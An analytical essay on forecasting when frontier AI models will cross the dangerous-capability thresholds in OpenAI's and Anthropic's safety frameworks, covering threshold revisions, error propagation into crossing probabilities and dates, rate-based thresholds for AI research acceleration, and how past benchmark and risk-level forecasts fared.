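A forecast can also fail because the company rewrites the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, which had rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and thought that societal responses to persuasion did not relieve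 OpenAI of responsibility.

When OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, earlier forecasts of when it would declare a model Critical in persuasion could no longer be resolved. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in the framework it uses to comply with European and Californian law, but it calls its approach exploratory and has not defined levels that a forecast could refer to.

Anthropic has kept its AI-research threshold but changed the test several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 3.0, in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company clarified that it meant the progress of AI itself. That is harder to meet, because doubling the work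 that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results.

The current version also compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, measured over at least three model generations. If progress had already sped up by 2024, as Epoch AI's index suggests, this baseline is harder to exceed than an average that starts in 2018. A forecaster could have predicted the pace of progress correctly and still been wrong about the declaration because the baseline had changed.

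The higher biology threshold changed too. Anthropic introduced it in March 2025 for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In May 2026 it revised the definition, which now concerns replacing scarce experts. The trials of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 took place before that revision. An uplift near 2 was close to a warning signal under the old definition, but it doesn't show how close a model is to the new threshold. A model might double the quality of a novice's plan without being able to replace a leading specialist, and the reverse is also possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to both thresholds since its previous report.

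People disagree about whether such flexibility is an improvement. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to revise its framework, but point out that without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

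Because a company may revise its threshold definitions, a forecaster can separately ask when a model will be able to do what a specific version describes, such as Anthropic's version 3.4, and when the company will declare a crossing under whatever version is then in force. Benchmark trends mostly help answer the first question. The second also requires judging how cautious the company is and how likely it is to change the definition.

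A proposal OpenAI made late in 2026 could link thresholds more closely to trends. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond each one. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. Because perplexity is a general measure of progress, its trend would directly help forecast when models will reach a limit. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

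## How errors combine into a probability and a date

Using benchmark trends to forecast when a model will cross a dangerous capability threshold requires three estimates: the index score a future model will reach, the model's residual on the dangerous task, and the index score that corresponds to the threshold as worded. The errors in all three combine into a single figure, which is used to calculate both the probability that a model will have crossed the threshold by a given date and the likely error in the forecast crossing date.

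### The crossing probability

Suppose the loading is 1, so that one index point is also one point of the dangerous ability. Let θ be the forecast index, u the forecast residual and c the best estimate of the threshold's position. The forecast margin is

m = θ + u − c

A positive margin means that the forecaster expects a crossing. The true margin will differ from m because of the errors in θ, u and c. If those errors are independent and average zero, their variances add up:

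s² = σ_θ² + σ_u² + σ_c²

Here s is the standard deviation of the combined error. The model crosses if the true margin is above zero. If the combined error follows a bell curve, the probability of that is

P = Φ(m/s)

where Φ is the same function as in the normal seats-votes curve. The sensitivity, or the change in P per extra point of margin, is

φ(m/s)/s

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The sensitivity is greatest when the margin is zero. There it is about 0.4/s, the same form as responsiveness in an election, with s in place of the spread of the districts.

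This example uses illustrative errors of 3 points for the index, 4 for the residual and 6 for the threshold's position. Epoch AI's 90% band for a record-setting model in December 2026 implies an index error of about 3 points. Nobody seems to have measured the other two errors for a dangerous capability. The residual is unlikely to be negligible, since Ho and colleagues' fitted equation explains on average only 71% of the variation in scores, even on benchmarks inside the index with more than 25 results. The combined error is √(9 + 16 + 36), or about 7.8 points.

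Suppose the margin should be zero, which gives a 50% chance, but the forecaster's index is 3 points too high. The forecaster will calculate Φ(3/7.8), or 65%. A forecaster who also counts only the index error will calculate Φ(3/3), or 84%.

| Forecast margin (index points) | Probability, all three errors | Probability, index error only |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10% | 0.04% |
| −6 | 22% | 2% |
| −3 | 35% | 16% |
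| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +3 | 65% | 84% |
| +6 | 78% | 98% |
| +10 | 90% | 99.96% |

A forecaster who counts only the index error will be overconfident on both sides of the threshold. At a margin of 6 points, they expect to be wrong in one case in 50 but will be wrong in more than one in five. This overconfidence is more dangerous when the model seems to be well below the threshold. At 10 points below, they treat a crossing as practically impossible, when the chance is one in ten.

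Near the threshold, this forecaster also overreacts to changes in the index. One extra index point adds 13 percentage points to the probability if s is 3, but only 5 if s is 7.8. Ten points from the threshold, the forecaster underreacts instead, because an extra index point hardly changes the index-only probability but still changes the full formula's probability by about 2 percentage points.

The opening section's example of a two-point miss put the threshold at exactly 160. If the residual and the threshold's position are uncertain too, a forecast of 159 means a 45% chance of crossing and a forecast of 161 means 55%. The forecaster can still be wrong about whether the model crosses, but with these errors, the two-point miss would seldom be the main reason.

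Error in the index forecast accounts for only 15% of the combined variance here, and error in the threshold's position for 59%. A perfect index forecast would reduce s from 7.8 points to 7.2, whereas halving the error in the threshold's position would reduce it to 5.8. Much of the uncertainty remains even after the finished model is tested. If it scores 163, with a measurement error of 2 points, and the best estimate of the threshold is 160, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is 66%, almost the same as before its release.

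### When the simple formula needs adjusting

Dividing the errors in the residual and the threshold's position by the loading converts them to index points. The combined error falls to 4.7 points with a loading of 2 and rises to 14.7 with a loading of 0.5. The loading is also an estimate, so its error should be added too.

Variances add this simply only if the errors are independent. A developer that puts unusual effort into programming might raise both the index and the hacking residual. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, s would rise from 7.8 to 8.5 points, and a three-point margin would give a probability of 64% instead of 65%. Modest correlations between the parts of a single forecast therefore have little effect on the probability.

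A consistent bias matters more. The formula assumes that errors average zero, but they don't in a forecast of when a cautious developer will declare a crossing. If a company declares a crossing as soon as a model comes within 8 points of the threshold, a model with an even chance of having the ability has an 85% chance of prompting a declaration. The forecaster has to shift c by those 8 points, because a larger s would only pull the probability back towards 50%.

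### The crossing date

Let b be the trend in index points per year, and let T be the date when the forecast margin reaches zero. At any other date t, the margin is b(t − T), so the chance that a crossing has happened by then is

P(t) = Φ(b(t − T)/s)

This is a bell curve centred on T, with a standard deviation of

s/b

Dividing index points by the slope converts them into time. Ho and colleagues use this conversion to compare developers. The ten best models in their comparison were within 0.2 units of each other on the original scale, or about four months at 0.55 units a year.

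Epoch AI's first estimate of the slope since April 2024 was 15.5 points a year. With an s of 7.8 points, the date error is 7.8/15.5 of a year, or six months. If the slope were 8 points a year, close to the pace before 2024, the same s would give a date error of almost twelve months. At 15.5 points a year, a loading of 2 would reduce the date error to under four months, and a loading of 0.5 would raise it to more than eleven.

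With a date error of six months, the 10th and 90th percentiles on METR's form are just under eight months either side of the median. The 20% date is five months before the median, and it suits a developer for whom being a month late is four times as bad as being a month early. If the benchmark average rose 8 points a year, the 20% date would be ten months before the median.

For thresholds further away, uncertainty about the slope adds to the date error. If w is the expected wait in years and σ_b the error in the slope, the variance of the date is approximately

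(s/b)² + (w·σ_b/b)²

Epoch AI's 90% range for the slope, 13 to 18 points a year, implies a σ_b of about 1.5 points a year, or 10% of the slope. This increases the date error from 6 months to 6.5 for a threshold two years away, and to just under 8 for one four years away. The errors are also larger on the late side. A threshold 31 points above the current record would take two years to reach at 15.5 points a year, about three months less at 18, and almost five months more at 13.

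Like Epoch AI's forecast band, that range leaves out any future change in slope. If progress immediately slowed to 8 points a year, the same 31 points would take nearly four years instead of two. A change of that size would affect the date far more than all the other errors combined.

Models also arrive one at a time, while the trend line is continuous. If a developer finishes a leading model every four months, the first model past the threshold will come an average of two months after the trend line crosses it.

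### Even odds at a fixed date

The probability that the threshold has been crossed by the median date is 50%, however fast the trend is. A steeper trend makes the probability change more quickly before and after that date.

| Time after the median date | 15.5 points a year | 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 69% | 60% |
| 6 months | 84% | 70% |
| 12 months | 98% | 85% |

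At 15.5 points a year, a developer can be about two-thirds confident that the crossing will fall within six months of the median. That is precise enough to schedule security work or hire staff. But if the median is in mid-November, the chance of a crossing by 31 December is only 60%. For any deadline within six weeks of the median, the chance is between 40% and 60%. Even perfect index forecasts would reduce the date error only from 6.0 months to 5.6.

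Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that it doesn't matter whether a model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16, and that policymakers should watch the slope instead. This is sensible for planning, because if the time horizon doubles every four months, the difference between 12 and 16 hours is less than two months of progress. But if a rule applied to every model with a time horizon above 14 hours, that difference would determine whether the model was covered.

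Forecasters can also go wrong by treating each new model as an independent chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of having crossed it and its successor has a 65% chance. If the two chances were independent, the chance that neither had crossed would be only 18%. But much of the uncertainty is about where the threshold is, which is the same for both models. If the two estimates shared all their errors, the chance that neither had crossed would be 35%. So if the first model turns out to be below the threshold, the forecaster should also lower the estimate for the second.

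### Six thresholds at once

In an election with 600 toss-up seats, independent local errors would typically change a party's total by only about 2% of the seats. A safety framework has too few thresholds for errors to cancel that much. With six thresholds, each at even odds, the expected number of crossings is three and the standard deviation is 1.2, or 20% of the thresholds. Even with independent errors, a forecast of three crossings would be wrong by two or more about 22% of the time.

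The errors aren't independent, because every threshold uses the same index forecast. The thresholds may also all be misplaced in the same direction, for example if all the tests make models look less capable than they are. The table still uses errors of 3, 4 and 6 points and a margin of zero for each threshold.

| Errors common to all six thresholds | Standard deviation of the number crossed | Chance of no crossings | Chance of six crossings |
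|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2% | 2% |
| Index | 1.5 | 4% | 4% |
| Index and threshold position | 2.3 | 24% | 24% |

If the thresholds share only the index error, the totals change only slightly, because it is the smallest of the three errors. If they also share the position error, they tend to be crossed together or not at all. The average is still three crossings, but there is almost an even chance that the actual number is either zero or six. A developer that expects to finish safeguards for biology before it starts on cyber could need both sets of safeguards in the same month.

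A large surprise in the index has a similar effect. Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend line. Suppose a forecaster had given each of six thresholds a 50% chance of being crossed, then learned that the index would be 6 points higher. Each chance would rise to 78%, and the expected number of crossings would rise from 3 to 4.7, even though the forecaster had learned nothing about any specific danger.

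### A threshold defined by speed

Rate thresholds avoid one of these problems. They compare the slope of the index with an earlier slope, so nobody has to determine which index score corresponds to a dangerous ability. But a slope depends on differences between scores, so errors in those scores matter more.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a rate threshold for automated AI research that all the leading companies could accept as a minimum. A developer would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as their earlier trend for at least three months. If a new model scores C₂ on date t₂ and an earlier leading model from the same company scored C₁ on date t₁, the rate of progress is

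r = (C₂ − C₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

The threshold is crossed when the two models are at least three months apart and r is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀. A company that releases models more often has to compare the new one with an older predecessor. The baseline must come from a fixed period, because otherwise a long acceleration would keep raising it and r/r₀ might never reach 5.

Anterola and colleagues chose a factor of five because OpenAI's Critical threshold requires fivefold progress "for several months". They take this to mean three months, and show that it produces as much extra progress as Anthropic's doubling does in a year. Three months at five times the baseline rate gives 15 months of ordinary progress, and a year at double the rate gives 24, so both gain 12 months.

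However, the two tests treat a steady acceleration very differently. A company that improved at four times the baseline for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the fivefold line. Anterola and colleagues intend that line as a minimum standard, and companies could adopt stricter thresholds.

### How fast Claude Mythos Preview improved

Anterola and colleagues tried their test on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's and isn't directly comparable with it. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

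The baseline is 16.4 points a year, calculated from the scores of Claude 3 Opus (122) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138), which were 357 days apart. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. The result depends on which earlier model Mythos Preview is compared with.

| Compared with | Earlier score | Days between models | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
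| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 61 | 53.8 | 3.29 |

Neither ratio reaches five, and only the comparison with Opus 4.5 meets the three-month minimum. For that ratio to reach five, Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175.

Suppose each score has an independent error of 3 points. The difference between two scores then has an error of 3√2, or 4.2 points. Converting this to a yearly rate and dividing by the baseline gives

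error in the ratio = (4.2 × 365/days)/16.4

which is 0.7 for the comparison with Opus 4.5 and 1.6 for the comparison with Opus 4.6. The error more than doubles because the same 4.2 points are spread over less than half the time. The two ratios are therefore well within the range that measurement error alone could explain.

The 3-point error is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In Epoch AI's public data to December 2025, the 90% intervals imply errors of about 3.9 points for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. If neighbouring models share part of their error, that part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which makes a rate easier to measure. With half the variance shared, the errors in the ratios would fall to 0.5 and 1.1. However, shared errors also make a set of level thresholds harder to forecast.

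These calculations treat the baseline as exact. If its two scores also have errors of 3 points, the errors in the ratios rise to about 1.0 and 1.8. They also become lopsided, because a baseline that is too high puts the true ratio further above the estimate than a baseline too low by the same amount puts it below. Without other information, there is about a 6% chance that the true ratio is above five with Opus 4.5, and a 20% chance with Opus 4.6.

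The choice of baseline could matter even more. Anterola and colleagues allow a baseline that starts in 2018, when progress was probably slower. Epoch AI's slope before April 2024 was 8.3 points a year. Dividing Mythos Preview's two rates by that slope would give 5.3 and 6.5, both above the line. The two indexes differ, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that the choice of baseline could decide the result.

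A jump from one model to the next is weak evidence of a lasting change, and Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single result should barely affect the best estimate of the trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it. The proposed test counts only models that set a new company record, so Opus 4.7's ordinary score would not have affected it.

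The test also gives developers an incentive to wait, because each month of delay adds almost 7 points to the improvement needed for a crossing. Anterola and colleagues accept that outside auditors might have to check unreleased models.

### Fivefold progress and Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's threshold differs from the July proposal in more than the size of the acceleration.

| | July 2026 proposal | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
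|---|---|---|
| Pace | Five times the baseline for at least three months | Twice the baseline |
| Baseline | A fixed period, such as 2024 | The pace expected without significant AI help, and the fastest extended pace seen without it |
| Evidence | Scores of models from one company | Progress that the company observes or expects |
| Cause | Meant to be AI, but not part of the calculation | AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling |

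Anthropic's policy gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. In it, a year of baseline progress combines three times as much computing power with algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

A doubling in the pace of progress can be as easy to detect as a fivefold increase if it is measured over a longer period. With a baseline of 16.4 points a year, a doubling adds 16.4 points over a year, and a fivefold increase adds the same amount over three months. If each score has an error of 3 points, this extra progress is almost four times the error in the difference between two scores. Either increase is harder to detect when the true pace is close to the threshold.

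Doubling the baseline pace over the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would have required a gain of 12 points, and Mythos Preview gained 16. Allowing for errors in all four scores, the chance that the true pace was at least double the baseline is about 77%. On these data, a doubling is therefore likely and a fivefold pace unlikely, though 134 days is a short period for judging a lasting change.

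Using more models reduces the effect of any one score. Anthropic's method, as hugobowne describes it, fits one line to the models before a break and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. But the forecaster must also choose where to put the break. When Epoch AI used a similar method on the whole industry's records, it found that progress since 2024 was 1.85 times as fast as before, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1. Even with four years of data, it couldn't tell whether the pace had doubled.

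The most detailed estimate for one company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company over eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They found that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

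METR's estimate is good evidence that progress sped up considerably, but if the 95% interval covers all the uncertainty, the chance that the pace had at least doubled is roughly 40%.

Anthropic's August risk report had the same problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97, which is so close to two that the size of the error hardly changes the probability that the true ratio is above two. That probability is 44% with an error of 0.2 and 48% with an error of 0.6.

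### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The cause of any doubling is also uncertain. The chance of meeting Anthropic's test is the chance that the pace has doubled, multiplied by the chance that, if it has, AI plausibly caused much of the doubling. For example, a 77% chance of a doubling and a 50% chance that AI plausibly caused much of it give a 39% chance of meeting the test.

Todd offers several other explanations for Mythos Preview's jump. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have just been catching up. It may also have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use and may be about five times as large. In that case, the company would have made some progress early but couldn't sustain that pace. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for a similar jump in training or experimental computing power. They also argue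 that faster progress could justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because dangerous abilities of every kind would arrive sooner.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and its contribution alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. That would fail a test that required AI to double the pace by itself. Under Anthropic's wording, AI only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so 80% would probably be enough if the overall pace doubled.

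When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, responded to METR's report with another explanation. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began training its models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic's later speedup may therefore be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, arriving a year after OpenAI's. If so, Anthropic's pace could double without AI having done much of the research.

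An acceleration may start for one reason and continue for another. Zinner notes that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining it. Cotra (2026) gives a possible reason in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up a faster pace takes more and more work, and the human workforce isn't growing fast enough to supply it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy doesn't explain how to treat an acceleration whose cause changes.

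Cotra also estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers. If AI is making algorithms improve two to three times as fast, and research depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, the labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Squaring also widens the gap between the low and high estimates, from a factor of 1.5 for algorithms to 2.25 for labour. This is a reason to be careful with claims about researchers' productivity inferred from a benchmark trend.

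### Dating a rate threshold

A steady trend will eventually reach any level threshold above it, but it will never reach a rate threshold above its current rate, because that rate doesn't change. For a rate threshold, the slope in the date formula must therefore be the speed at which the ratio is rising. METR's interval implies an error of about 0.33 in the ratio. If the ratio were rising by 0.5 a year, the error in the crossing date would be about eight months. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's pace rose only once, the ratio could stay at 1.9 indefinitely. More data would then make it clearer whether the ratio was above or below two, but there would be no crossing date to forecast.

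Whether the ratio will keep rising is harder to judge than its current value. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck or diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. METR also says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts of how future models will perform, so outsiders can't calculate how large an error would reverse Anthropic's November declaration.

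## What past forecasts got right and wrong

Few people have published forecasts of both benchmark scores and capability thresholds, and even fewer of those forecasts have come due. The largest test so far is a survey about 2025, run by the website AI Digest with a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Respondents estimated both benchmark scores and the risk levels that OpenAI would report, so the results give some idea of whether people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast risk levels well. When a risk-level forecast is wrong, the forecaster may have misjudged general progress, how closely a particular ability follows it, or what the company would announce.

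### Benchmark scores in the 2025 survey

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). All questions were optional, and 345 to 380 people answered each benchmark question. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the sample did not represent average opinion, even among scientists.

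The five benchmarks cover different skills. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software faults, Cybench uses capture-the-flag exercises, and OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Score given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
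|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, respondents expected an average of 62.5%, and the actual average was 69%, an error of 6.5 points. The error was three times as large on Cybench, the only one of the five benchmarks that directly tests a dangerous ability.

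Respondents' forecasts were too low on Cybench but too high on SWE-bench Verified. They more likely misjudged how general progress would affect each domain than general progress itself, because an error about general progress should have pushed both forecasts in the same direction. Individual records fit this explanation. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff did well on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, but that some of them expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

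Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting score. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. In log-odds, the scale the ECI equation uses, the median forecast was 1.03 too low, and the gap between 35% and 45% is 0.42. If respondents added the improvement they expected to the score they were given, the outdated score accounts for about 40% of the error.

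Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two other causes of error. Some respondents called Cybench hard without extrapolating its trend. Others thought developers would withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. A benchmark forecast can therefore fail because the forecaster misjudges what companies will disclose, just as a forecast of a declared threshold crossing can.

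The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because its accuracy came from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Combining the two groups gave 40%, within a point of the actual result. A developer relying on one forecaster in early December would not have benefited from this cancellation.

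The tests also varied. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and the Cybench result covers 39 of the 40 tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score comes from a noticeably different test. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the interval figure in the table may refer to the lower score.

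Respondents showed little sign of general overconfidence about benchmark scores, although five benchmarks are a small sample however many people answer. Across the five benchmark questions, 81% of their 80% intervals contained the result. By contrast, only 58% of their intervals for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did, and the actual revenue was almost twice the median forecast.

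### Three risk levels that rose

The survey also covered the four risk categories in OpenAI's original framework, which rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical before safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level by the end of 2025.

| Category | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
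| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |

A Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities. For each question, it takes the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. For the three settled questions, it is

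(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²)/3 = 0.26

The respondents' median benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but their forecasts of the risk levels were no better than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

The forecasters' score of 0.26 is consistent with skill. If the three median probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, the expected score would be 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 0.26 would be an ordinary result. Under the same assumptions, all three levels would rise about 12% of the time. But the outcomes weren't independent, since they all depended on one company's models, one framework and the same year of general progress. If the levels tended to rise together, the chance of all three rising could have been as high as 30%.

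With so few questions, the score also depends heavily on how the organisers settled the weapons question, enough to make the same forecasts look good or useless. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because the new framework tracked the risk differently. They later counted it as a yes. Leaving it out would have given a Brier score of 0.14, and counting it as a no would have given 0.12.

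The cyber and autonomy forecasts both gave the correct outcome a probability above 50%, and both questions resolved quickly. OpenAI rated its Deep Research tool Medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium for autonomy before it changed the framework.

The weapons forecast was the clear miss. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 probably met the definition of High, and attributes the miss mainly to respondents underestimating how much models could help people with basic training. If so, respondents misjudged how general AI progress would carry over to biology. But the question was whether OpenAI would report a High rating, and GPT-5, the first model it treated as High, got that rating only as a precaution. A respondent could have been right about GPT-5's abilities and still have lost points. At least part of the error, and perhaps most of it, was therefore about what OpenAI would announce.

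Other forecasters were no more certain. An undated snapshot of the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) shows a community estimate of 40%, from nine people. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5's release, quotes forecasting-platform odds of 65% that OpenAI would report High and 37% that Anthropic would announce a model at its own equivalent level. By then, both companies had applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. Unless the odds were out of date, forecasters were still unsure whether those precautionary decisions would count as crossing the thresholds.

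### From release dates to benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a formula instead of a crowd. Their method starts from a model's release date, estimates its general ability, and then converts that ability into a benchmark score. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into an Elo rating, the type of rating used in chess. The two steps are

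Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

where σ is the same S-curve as in the ECI equation, and the researchers estimate c, d, e and f from past models. The first step uses only models that set a record. The second uses all models, on the assumption that leading models convert general ability into benchmark scores in the same way as others. Elo has the role of the aggregate index here, and e that of the loading.

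Pimpale and colleagues compared this method with five others on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. Forecasting Elo from date and then scores from Elo gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for forecasting scores directly from date. Using the first principal component of the benchmark scores instead of Elo reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the team chose Elo because almost every leading model had a rating, while many lacked the necessary benchmark scores. Some test periods were only two months long, so these errors are a poor guide to forecasts a year ahead.

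The main forecasts were for January 2026. One set assumed that models would run in simple, general-purpose software, and the other that they would run in the best software publicly known for each test. This choice matters a great deal, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple software and 62% in the best.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple software | Forecast, best software | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
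|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The results are the highest scores anyone reported, so the best-software forecasts are the right ones to compare them with. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, well within the method's usual error. The forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low. The survey's respondents made nearly the same two errors by guessing.

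The curves in the second step all slope upwards, so a higher Elo forecast would have improved the Cybench forecast but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified. Even perfect knowledge of future Elo ratings could not have corrected both, which again points to the link between Elo and the domain. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models. That fits the Cybench result, but on its own it would suggest that the SWE-bench Verified forecast should have been too low as well.

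The paper's best-software forecast is 33 points above its simple-software forecast for SWE-bench Verified, but only 11 points above it for Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap was smaller for Cybench because far fewer people had tried to get high scores on it. The past results used for the hacking forecast therefore probably understated what models could already do, which would have made the forecast for 2026 too low as well. Published hacking scores depend on how hard people have tried to raise them, so a forecaster who treats them as fixed measurements will predict scores that are too low if someone later tries harder.

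The RE-Bench forecast is harder to grade because it assumed little effort to improve the software. The researchers' best guess was that models would reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 by the end of 2025, on five of the seven problems. The best guess was about a year late, but the result fell within the interval, which spanned almost eight years.

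### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The largest miss in these forecasts was in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

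Nobody asked these participants to forecast a general index, so we can't directly measure how much of their error came from underestimating general progress. But that probably doesn't explain most of it. Leading models typically gained about 8 points on the ECI in six months. If participants answered six months before o3 matched the virologists, underestimating general progress could alone explain a forecast of after 2030 only if they expected those 8 points to take more than five years, about a tenth of the actual pace. It's more plausible that they misjudged how capable the models of the time already were in virology, or how quickly virology skill would follow from general improvement.

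The test measured written answers, and the same institute soon had evidence about practical work. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an experiment by the nonprofit Active Site in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many novices completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

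| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
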